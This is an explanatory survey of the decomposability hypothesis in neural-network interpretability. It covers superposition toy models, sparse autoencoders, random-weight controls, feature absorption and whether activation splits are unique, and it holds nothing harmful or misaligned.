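# The decomposability hypothesis: do network activations split into independent features?

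## What does the decomposability hypothesis claim?

Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models and image recognisers, process an input in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. According to the decomposability hypothesis, every such list is a combination of features. Features are separate things that the network represents about the input, such as "this text is in French", and a person can understand each one without knowing the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated decomposability as one half of the linear representation hypothesis. The other half, linearity, is that each feature has a direction and that active features add together.

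The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Use of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" grew from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the correct formulation, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the phrase covers a family of claims. Discussions tend to leave out decomposability. For example, Lee and colleagues give only the part about directions when they restate the 2022 hypothesis.

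### A layer with two neurons

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, with one number for each neuron. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, French text adds (2, 1) to its activation vector, and a question adds (−1, 2). The activation vector is then (0, 0) for an English statement, (2, 1) for a French statement, (−1, 2) for an English question and (1, 3) for a French question.

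French and being a question are each represented by a direction rather than by a single neuron. The second neuron goes up for both, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Anyone who knows the two directions can work out that (1, 3) is one part French plus one part question. In general, if feature *i* has direction W*ᵢ* and strength x*ᵢ*, a linear layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the active features.

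### Two wordings and a ladder of properties

Elhage and colleagues define decomposability to mean that "network representations can be described in terms of independently understandable features". They also define it to mean that activations split into features, and that each feature's meaning stays the same whatever values the others take.

The first wording is about what a person can understand, while the second is about how the code works. A code usually satisfies both or neither. Suppose one number stands for French when a second number is high and for legal language when the second number is low. Nobody could interpret the first number without checking the second, so the code fails on both wordings. But a code can also satisfy only one of them. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a loop counter, the variable a program uses to track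 how often it has repeated a step. The counter's meaning is fixed, whatever the other variables hold. Yet it matches nothing in the program's input or output, and a person can make sense of it only by understanding the program around it. A network full of such counters would satisfy the second wording and fail the first.

Decomposability is the first of four properties, each stricter than the one before. The second is linearity. The third is the absence of superposition, which means that the representation stores no more features than its dimensions can hold without overlap (formally, the matrix WᵀW is invertible). The fourth is alignment with the neurons, where every feature has its own neuron. The French-and-questions layer has the first three properties but not the fourth. Elhage and colleagues expect decomposability and linearity to be widespread in real networks, and the two stricter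 properties to hold only sometimes.

### What "independent" means here

The word "independent" can mean at least three things. Each feature might be understandable on its own. Features might be statistically independent, so that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of another. Or they might be separately changeable, so that an experimenter can alter one inside the network without changing the rest.

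Elhage and colleagues claim only that each feature can be understood on its own; both of their wordings concern understanding or meaning. They use statistical independence as a modelling choice. Many of their experiments use artificial data in which each feature switches on independently of the others, and they list as an open question how their results change when features are not independent. They are less precise when comparing their ideas with neuroscience, where they describe decomposability as representing things as "compositions of independent features". "Independent" could have any of the three senses there.

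These senses of independence are different. French text and accented letters tend to occur together, so the two features are far from statistically independent, but a person can understand either one without the other. "Dog" and "animal" can also be understood separately, but an experimenter could not switch off "animal", leave "dog" on and get a coherent description of anything.

Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues on concepts that are "causally separable", meaning that one can be changed without changing the other. Gender and language are an example, since changing "king" to "queen" need not turn the word into French. Park and colleagues found that the directions for such concepts are at right angles when angles are measured in a suitable way. Later researchers observed that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in spaces with very many dimensions, which somewhat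 weakens the significance of this finding.

### What counts as a feature

A hypothesis about features requires a definition of "feature." Elhage and colleagues try three, but acknowledge that they don't have a good one.

While writing, Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models. Defining a feature as any function of the input would be too broad, since "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, would count just as "cat" and "car" do. Requiring that humans understand the property would exclude any chemical pattern that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might rely on but no chemist has described, and such a pattern ought to count.

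They call this definition "slightly circular", and in a footnote they admit a worse problem. Many of a network's features may still share neurons, however large the network grows. If some features matter more than others, any particular feature should get its own neuron at some size, but nobody can say what that size is for a feature that researchers have only guessed at. The definition is therefore less useful for these features than for ones already found in their own neurons.

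Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, preferred a fourth definition. His note from the same year, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022), suggests that features are whatever "independent units" a representation can be split into. That definition makes the decomposability hypothesis nearly a tautology, since activations obviously split into whatever units they split into. The hypothesis is still a real claim because it assumes that such units exist and that there are few enough to be worth listing.

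Researchers have not since settled on one meaning of "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that they use the word for single neurons, directions and circuit components, among other things, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### The argument from the curse of dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues call decomposability "ultimately the most important" of the four properties because it reduces how much someone has to study. A set of *n* yes-or-no features allows 2ⁿ combinations, but someone who can understand each feature alone needs only *n* descriptions. With thirty features, that means thirty descriptions instead of a little over a billion, which is more than anyone could finish.

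Olah gives the argument at length in a 2022 note. The space of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. This usually raises the question of how a network can learn a function over so vast a space from limited data. Olah points out that it equally raises the question of how anyone could understand that function. Considering only realistic inputs, an approach that once attracted Olah, doesn't solve the problem. Realistic inputs are a much smaller set, but they still vary in a great many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

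Programmers avoid the same problem when they reverse engineer software. They don't test it on every input, because the code is a compact description of what the software does. But to understand the code, they must first divide the computer's memory into variables. A reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. Olah compares a network's parameters to a program's instructions and the network's activations to the program's memory. If the comparison holds, nobody can understand the parameters before splitting the activations into pieces that make sense separately.

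The saving depends on the second wording of the hypothesis. If the meaning of each of the thirty features depended on the values of all the others, each feature would need a separate entry for every setting of the remaining twenty-nine. That is over 500 million entries per feature, and nothing would be gained. If each feature's meaning depended on just three others, it would need eight entries, or 240 for the whole set. So the features don't have to be perfectly independent, as long as the meaning of each depends on only a few others.

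Elhage and colleagues also argue that "if we hope to reverse engineer neural networks, we need a property like decomposability." Researchers may need this property to reverse engineer a network that doesn't have it.

### Coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the idea with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A group of neurons, each either on or off, has to represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, which the neurons can encode in several ways.

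| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 16 colour-and-shape pairs |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | 4 colours and 4 shapes |
| Dense | 4 | up to 4 | 16 colour-and-shape pairs |

Only the compositional code has separate features for colour and shape. A red circle turns on the "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron, and each means the same thing whichever other neuron is active. The number of neurons this saves grows with the number of attributes. For objects with ten attributes of four values each, a compositional code needs 40 neurons, while a local code needs more than a million.

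The local code can distinguish scenes that the compositional code cannot, although it looks wasteful. In the compositional code, a red circle and a blue square shown together turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", exactly as a blue circle and a red square would. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and Elhage and colleagues say that their work does not address it.

Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. A probe for "red" would work on the local code because it could add up the four neurons for red objects. But in Olah's view the code has no "red" feature, only "red circle", "red square" and so on. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents it as a separate feature.

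In the dense code, each of the sixteen on-off patterns of four neurons represents one object. If 0110 stands for a red circle and 0111 for a blue triangle, an observer who knows only that the second neuron is on can infer very little about the object. A linear probe cannot pick out most colours or shapes. The code is decomposable only in the thin sense that each whole object counts as a feature. This requires as many features as objects, whereas decomposability was attractive because it required fewer.

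Olah argues more broadly that the two ways of economising compete. A set of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If features combine freely, *n* of them need 2ⁿ patterns, so *m* neurons can represent only *m* features. If features never occur together, the same neurons can represent 2ᵐ of them. Real networks may fall between these cases, with features that combine but seldom many at a time, which makes superposition possible.

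### Decomposable, linear and interpretable

A decomposable code doesn't have to be linear. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number. For example, if x = 0.73 and y = 0.4, keeping only the first decimal digit of x and writing the digit of y after it gives 0.74. The first digit gives x to within a tenth, and the rest gives y. This code stores two features, each with its own clear meaning, in one dimension, so they cannot have separate directions and do not simply add. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this often. Most of a network's computation is linear, so the network would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and training would probably have trouble finding such a code.

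Whether a code looks linear also depends on which features one looks for. The best-known case is a network that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues, but a more complex probe succeeded. This looked like a counterexample to linearity. In a comment published with the web version of Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda recounts that Olah predicted the network might be linear in a different set of features. Nanda then found that the network represents each square as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, and linear probes for those features reach 99% accuracy.

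The Othello result shows that whether a network satisfies the second wording can depend on the vocabulary used to describe it. The direction that means "mine" on every move means "black" on one move and "white" on the next if the board is described by color, depending on whose turn it is. This makes a failure hard to establish, because there may always be a better vocabulary that nobody has tried.

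Whether humans can interpret the units is a separate question. The unknown chemical pattern in AlphaFold could be a distinct unit with its own direction and still mean nothing to anyone for years. Smith uses "monosemanticity" for the assumption that every unit has one meaning humans can understand, and notes that linearity could hold even if monosemanticity is false. Even for apparently simple concepts, it is unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and "greyhound" may or may not deserve its own feature.

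### The strong and the weak reading

The decomposability hypothesis has a weak reading, on which some of what a network represents splits into features, and a strong reading, on which all of it does. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, draws the same distinction for the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many of the features that a network uses have directions, and in the strong version, all or nearly all do.

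Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, and warns against inferring the strong from the weak, because researchers can find many features and still know little about what they have missed. Some plans depend on the strong version. For example, Elhage and colleagues hope that researchers will one day be able to list all of a network's features and use the list to argue that the network will not do certain harmful things, an argument that a partial list cannot support.

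The strong version could turn out to be false, and Lee and colleagues think it already has. Some recurrent networks store the position of a word in concentric layers, like an onion, and language models place the days of the week around a circle. These are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is a single direction. They are much weaker evidence against decomposability, because a circle of weekdays can still be a unit that a person can understand on its own.

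The weak version has the opposite fault, because no counterexample can refute it. A defender can always answer, in Lee and colleagues' parody, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Support for it also doesn't accumulate in the usual way, because evidence about one feature does not carry over to the next and companies keep releasing new networks.

They propose making the claim local. A researcher should name one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs, then test whether some weighted sum of the activations predicts the feature with an average error below a limit set in advance. This makes linearity testable one feature at a time. Finding out whether the network uses that information requires an intervention. Decomposability is a claim about how features relate to one another, so a test of it would also have to vary the other features and check that the first keeps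 its meaning.

### Smith's objections

Smith's case against the strong version draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose someone explains how a chess player picks a legal move by saying that the player consults a board in the mind. This doesn't explain how the player picks a legal move on the mental board. The explanation must eventually end in a process that does not consult another representation. Saying that a network recognises Arabic because "it has an Arabic feature" is similarly incomplete. It tells us something about the format in which the network stores the result, but a feature that merely detects the Arabic alphabet would get the same label as one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar.

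A second objection is that some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that it shows in what the system does but isn't represented anywhere inside it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it, but the reasons for that preference may not be stored anywhere in the system. Smith offers this case only to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. Similarly, a network could use a collection of circuits and rules of thumb to "know" how a knight moves, without having a feature for the rule.

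Smith also doubts that a feature's meaning is the same everywhere. In small language models, Smith found units that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in the grammatical construction under study. Across the whole dataset, many of these units responded most strongly to something narrower. If meaning is use, as Smith argues following Wittgenstein, a feature's meaning may shift from one circuit to another. This observation bears directly on the second wording of the hypothesis, but it is informal.

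Smith later thought that the post had been too cautious and that its title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong. By then the regress seemed to Smith fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity: if a network understands a concept by switching on a feature for it, how does the feature understand the concept? Smith was also sceptical of a version in which features are the main units of the network's internal format and may or may not mean anything to a human, but called it more defensible and more interesting.

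This more modest version fits an existing distinction in philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, the internal unit that does the representing, and its content, the thing in the world that it represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* and object that researchers use "feature" for both. If a feature is a vehicle, the regress doesn't start, because the unit doesn't have to understand anything. Its content can come from its connections to the inputs, the outputs and the other units. Olah leans toward this view in a 2022 note, where he remarks that variables ultimately get their meaning from how the program's operations use them.

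I think this reply works, but it has a price, and the price is the phrase "independently understandable".

If meaning comes from use, nobody can fully understand a unit without looking at the units around it. Only the second wording, which says that a unit plays the same role whatever values the others take, is compatible with this view. The counting argument still works under that wording, as long as each unit has only a few connections that matter.

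The reply does not address tacit knowledge. Even if a network had clean, stable units throughout, some of its abilities could come from how those units interact, with no unit for the ability itself. In that case, only the weak reading would be true.

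## What do superposition and sparse autoencoders show about it?

A layer is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. This definition presupposes decomposability, because we can only count a layer's features if its activations split into separate ones. Evidence of superposition in a real network would therefore support decomposability too.

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, but such neurons are weak evidence for it. The French-and-questions layer has a polysemantic neuron but no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes experiments in which neurons became polysemantic although the network had enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Stronger evidence has to come from the features themselves, either in small networks where the experimenter already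 knows them or in real networks where researchers have to find them.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of numbers through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The input x has one entry per feature, and most entries are zero. A matrix W compresses it into a shorter activation vector, h = Wx, so the columns of W are the features' directions. The output is

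x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b is a list of adjustable offsets, called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

How a network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are usually active, the network represents the two most important ones, each with its own dimension, and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

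The toy model shows that separate features can survive compression, and that ordinary training can find a code that preserves them. But the experimenters put those features there, so the experiment cannot show that a language model has such features to compress. Elhage and colleagues themselves say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Five features in a plane

The pentagon shows how superposition works and how it fails. It has five feature directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction. When both vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

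| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.309. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 removes the neighbours' false readings. The bias also cuts feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.691, though the network can partly offset this by using longer directions.

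Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. Their sum has length 0.618 and points in the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. After the bias, the network outputs 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present. If features can vary in strength, no decoder could do better, because feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.618 gives exactly the same activation vector.

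Superposition therefore needs sparsity. Suppose the five features switch on independently. If each is active 50% of the time, 84% of the inputs that activate any feature activate at least two. That share falls to 20% if each is active 10% of the time, and to 2% if each is active 1% of the time. But rarity alone is not enough, because two rare features that always appeared together would interfere every time they were active.

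Shi and colleagues analyze the trade-off in a smaller case, with two yes-or-no features in one dimension, each active with probability *p*. Storing one feature and treating the other as always absent gives an expected squared error of *p*. Storing them in opposite directions fails only when both are active, and then it misses both, so the expected error is 2*p*². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

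### How many features fit

Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more features than a plane does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers a layer in which at most *k* of *m* features are active at once and the next layer reads each one with a weighted sum. It proves that a width of order *k*² log *m* is enough to hold the features, and that any code needs a width of at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). The constants depend on how much error is acceptable.

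The first half of the proof uses directions that overlap by less than ε/*k*, which random directions do if the layer is wide enough. Together, *k* active features then change any reading by less than ε. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. With this construction, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the width required, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it.

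A decoder that can search for the sparsest explanation needs a width of only about *k* log(*m*/*k*), but a network's next layer cannot run that search in one step. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the weighted sum does not help much. The result from Garg and colleagues answers the worry that layers are too narrow to hold all the concepts a language model needs. It gives no evidence that the concepts are stored as separate features, because the proof assumes they are.

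### How sparse autoencoders work

In a real network nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find them by rebuilding activation vectors from a few active parts. For an activation vector h it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first equation is the encoder, which decides how active each latent is. The second is the decoder, which adds up the active latents' directions to give ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the average of

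‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|.

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises latent activity, so a larger λ gives sparser latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. An SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has dimensions. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B that has 2,304 dimensions.

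Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. They will produce a dictionary of latents for any data, so the dictionary alone doesn't show that the latents match features of the network.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and, separately, Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on small language models and found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and found latents for things ranging from named entities to abstract concepts. Many researchers took these interpretable latents as a sign that SAEs had found the network's real features.

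### What SAEs leave unexplained

SAEs do not rebuild activations perfectly. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B account for about 85% of the variance. The error shrinks as SAEs grow, but Gao and colleagues found that it levels off above zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the activation vector explained between 15 and 72% of the variance in an SAE's error, depending on the SAE. This predictable part shrinks as SAEs grow, and probably includes features that smaller SAEs have not learned.

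In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across SAEs of equal sparsity, however many latents the SAEs had. They also trained new SAEs on this part alone. These reconstructed it less accurately than new SAEs reconstructed the predictable part, and their latents were less interpretable. The network also uses the unpredictable part, since leaving it out damaged the network's predictions in proportion to the part's size.

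This is a problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that everything splits into features. A slower search for the best latents on each input reduced this part of the error only slightly, so a bad choice of latents by the encoder is not the main cause. The strong version could still be true if the dictionary itself is wrong, or if the remaining error consists of features that are not single directions.

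### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They built activation vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9%.

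They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the other three found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of which were the most common ones.

The test was severe because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, a weighted sum probably cannot read every combination accurately. Still, TopK's success in the easier setting shows that an SAE could have found the directions. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents are correct. An SAE's failure to find features also does not show that there are none, since these data were built from features.

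For real networks, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions. The second, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent.

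They scored all of them in several ways. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to guess which of 100 passages activated it. Sparse probing measured how well the single best latent predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tested whether changing latents could make the network place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

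The best handicapped version scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Results for one SAE design show that which handicapped version is best depends on the measure.

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
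| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The random versions are also only partly random. In the table, the fixed decoder's directions come from a distribution fitted to real activations. A soft-frozen direction can tilt by up to 37 degrees, so even if it started at right angles to a feature, it could reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Such an SAE might learn blurred copies of the right directions. Under a tighter limit, where each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting position, it could reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with the feature. The scores then fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, still not far below full training.

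Some of the measures are insensitive. With tens of thousands of latents, one of them is likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance. The causal editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the random versions about 0.49, so these scores are weak evidence about any of them.

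### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the learned weights with random ones in several ways, and trained SAEs normally on the resulting models' activations. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

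In many settings, SAEs trained on the random networks scored about as well for interpretability as those trained on the real ones. The noise control scored close to chance. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that interpretability scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models, and it narrowed as model size increased.

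Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words) at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to the word *river* is as easy to describe and check as one that responds to a more abstract concept.

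One possible explanation is that text is already made of sparse parts. If an input vector is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz, which has the same strengths z and new directions WD. An untrained layer can therefore pass on a decomposition already present in its input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

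These controls refute the popular argument that SAEs must have found features the network learned because their latents are interpretable. They do not refute decomposability. The artificial data did contain features, which most SAEs missed, and the latents from random networks may accurately describe simple structure that was really there. The controls also do not show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and neither group claims that they do.

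### Features of the data or of the network

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 post from Apollo Research, generalizes this worry. Activations contain structure from the data as well as structure that the network uses, and a method that uses only activations cannot distinguish the two. If every input lies on a complicated curve, the activations will too, even if no computation in the network depends on that curve.

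The post returns to the example of coloured shapes, supposing that a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, such as "red square", because then only one latent is active for each object. Separate latents for colour and shape would need two. The authors acknowledge in the comments that separate latents could become the sparser choice if several colours and several shapes were active at once, but sparsity would still not show which description the network uses.

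In another example, ten neurons together approximate x², but the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. An SAE has to account for them too, and nothing in the activations distinguishes the direction the next layer uses.

Commenters replied that researchers can find out what a network uses by changing a latent and watching the output. One added that little is lost if an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" instead of "red", since their combined effect on later layers should be the same. The authors granted that they had no conclusive argument, but said that anyone who needs the later layers to identify the features has conceded their point.

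The objection is stronger against SAEs than against the hypothesis. Taken literally, the hypothesis is about activations, so it would hold even if a layer's activations split into parts only because the data does. But this would be of little use to anyone trying to reverse engineer the network, because those parts might not appear in its computations.

### Deleting single latents

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether networks depend on individual latents. They chose latents tied to a single token because the expected effect of deleting one is clear. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much the network's score for the latent's token changed. For comparison, they deleted other latents of similar strength.

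The tests covered 208 layers across seven pairings of a language model with a set of SAEs. In 178 of those layers, deleting the single-token latents lowered the token's score significantly more than deleting the other latents did. Deletions in early layers mostly disrupted later layers, while those in late layers changed the output directly. How much the network depended on a latent also varied with the kind of SAE.

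Part of this effect was expected, because Cho and colleagues had selected latents whose directions resembled the network's own vector for the token. But when they compared these latents with others that resembled token vectors just as closely, the effect remained significant in eight of nine checks. So at least some latents are more than patterns in the data.

Single-token latents are, however, the easiest cases. By a strict criterion, they make up about 1.5% of a layer's latents in GPT-2 Small and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, and they are also the kind that SAEs find in random networks. The experiment deleted latents one at a time without systematically varying the others, so it gives evidence about whether the network uses a latent, but not about whether the latent keeps its meaning when the others change.

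## Do activations split in only one way?

The French-and-questions layer splits in more than one way. One description uses two directions, French and question, and adds them for a French question. Another uses three directions, one each for French statements, English questions and French questions. Both rebuild every vector exactly. The second uses one more direction but is sparser, because it never uses more than one at a time.

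If many splits fit a network's activations equally well, we need a further argument to call one of them the network's own features. The decomposability hypothesis could still be true, but any list of features would partly reflect the choices of whoever made it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. Most of the evidence on whether networks have such a set comes from training several SAEs on the same network and comparing their latents.

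### Different seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a seed. If activations had one best split and training reliably found it, every seed would lead to the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

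Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of features. But they point out that SAE training has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve, so different runs may stop at different solutions even if one is best. The overlap between runs grew with longer training and was larger for SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

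The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B. Only 2% of latents strictly matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well.

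### Different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the moved latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Other latents duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented, so adding them made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers first removed the similar latents.

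The new latents are consistent with a single split, since a small dictionary has to leave some features out. The overlapping latents are harder to reconcile with a single split, because some of them resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To test whether such latents were compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The "Einstein" direction may share components with "scientist" and also contain something unique to it.

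Splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This seems harmless because anyone can combine the three to recover the original. Absorption is worse because it leaves a latent that unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs that fit its description.

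In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but inactive on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent also pointed slightly in the "starts with S" direction, and it was active enough to contribute about as much in that direction as the main latent usually did. Deleting the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but deleting it had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction.

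This happens because the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and each has strength 1. Two separate latents add 2 to the sum. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector but adds only √2, or about 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they switched on independently. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature was inactive whenever the narrower feature was active. The data had a correct split that the SAE missed, so absorption counts against SAEs more than against the idea of a single split. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition, which is that training tends to recover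 features when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. A hierarchy breaks this condition because switching off "starts with S" forces "short" to zero.

### When a split is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the postulate

f(x) = Az(x).

Here f(x) is the activation vector for input x, the M columns of A are unit-length feature directions, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero on any input. This is the linear representation hypothesis with an explicit limit on how many features can be active at once.

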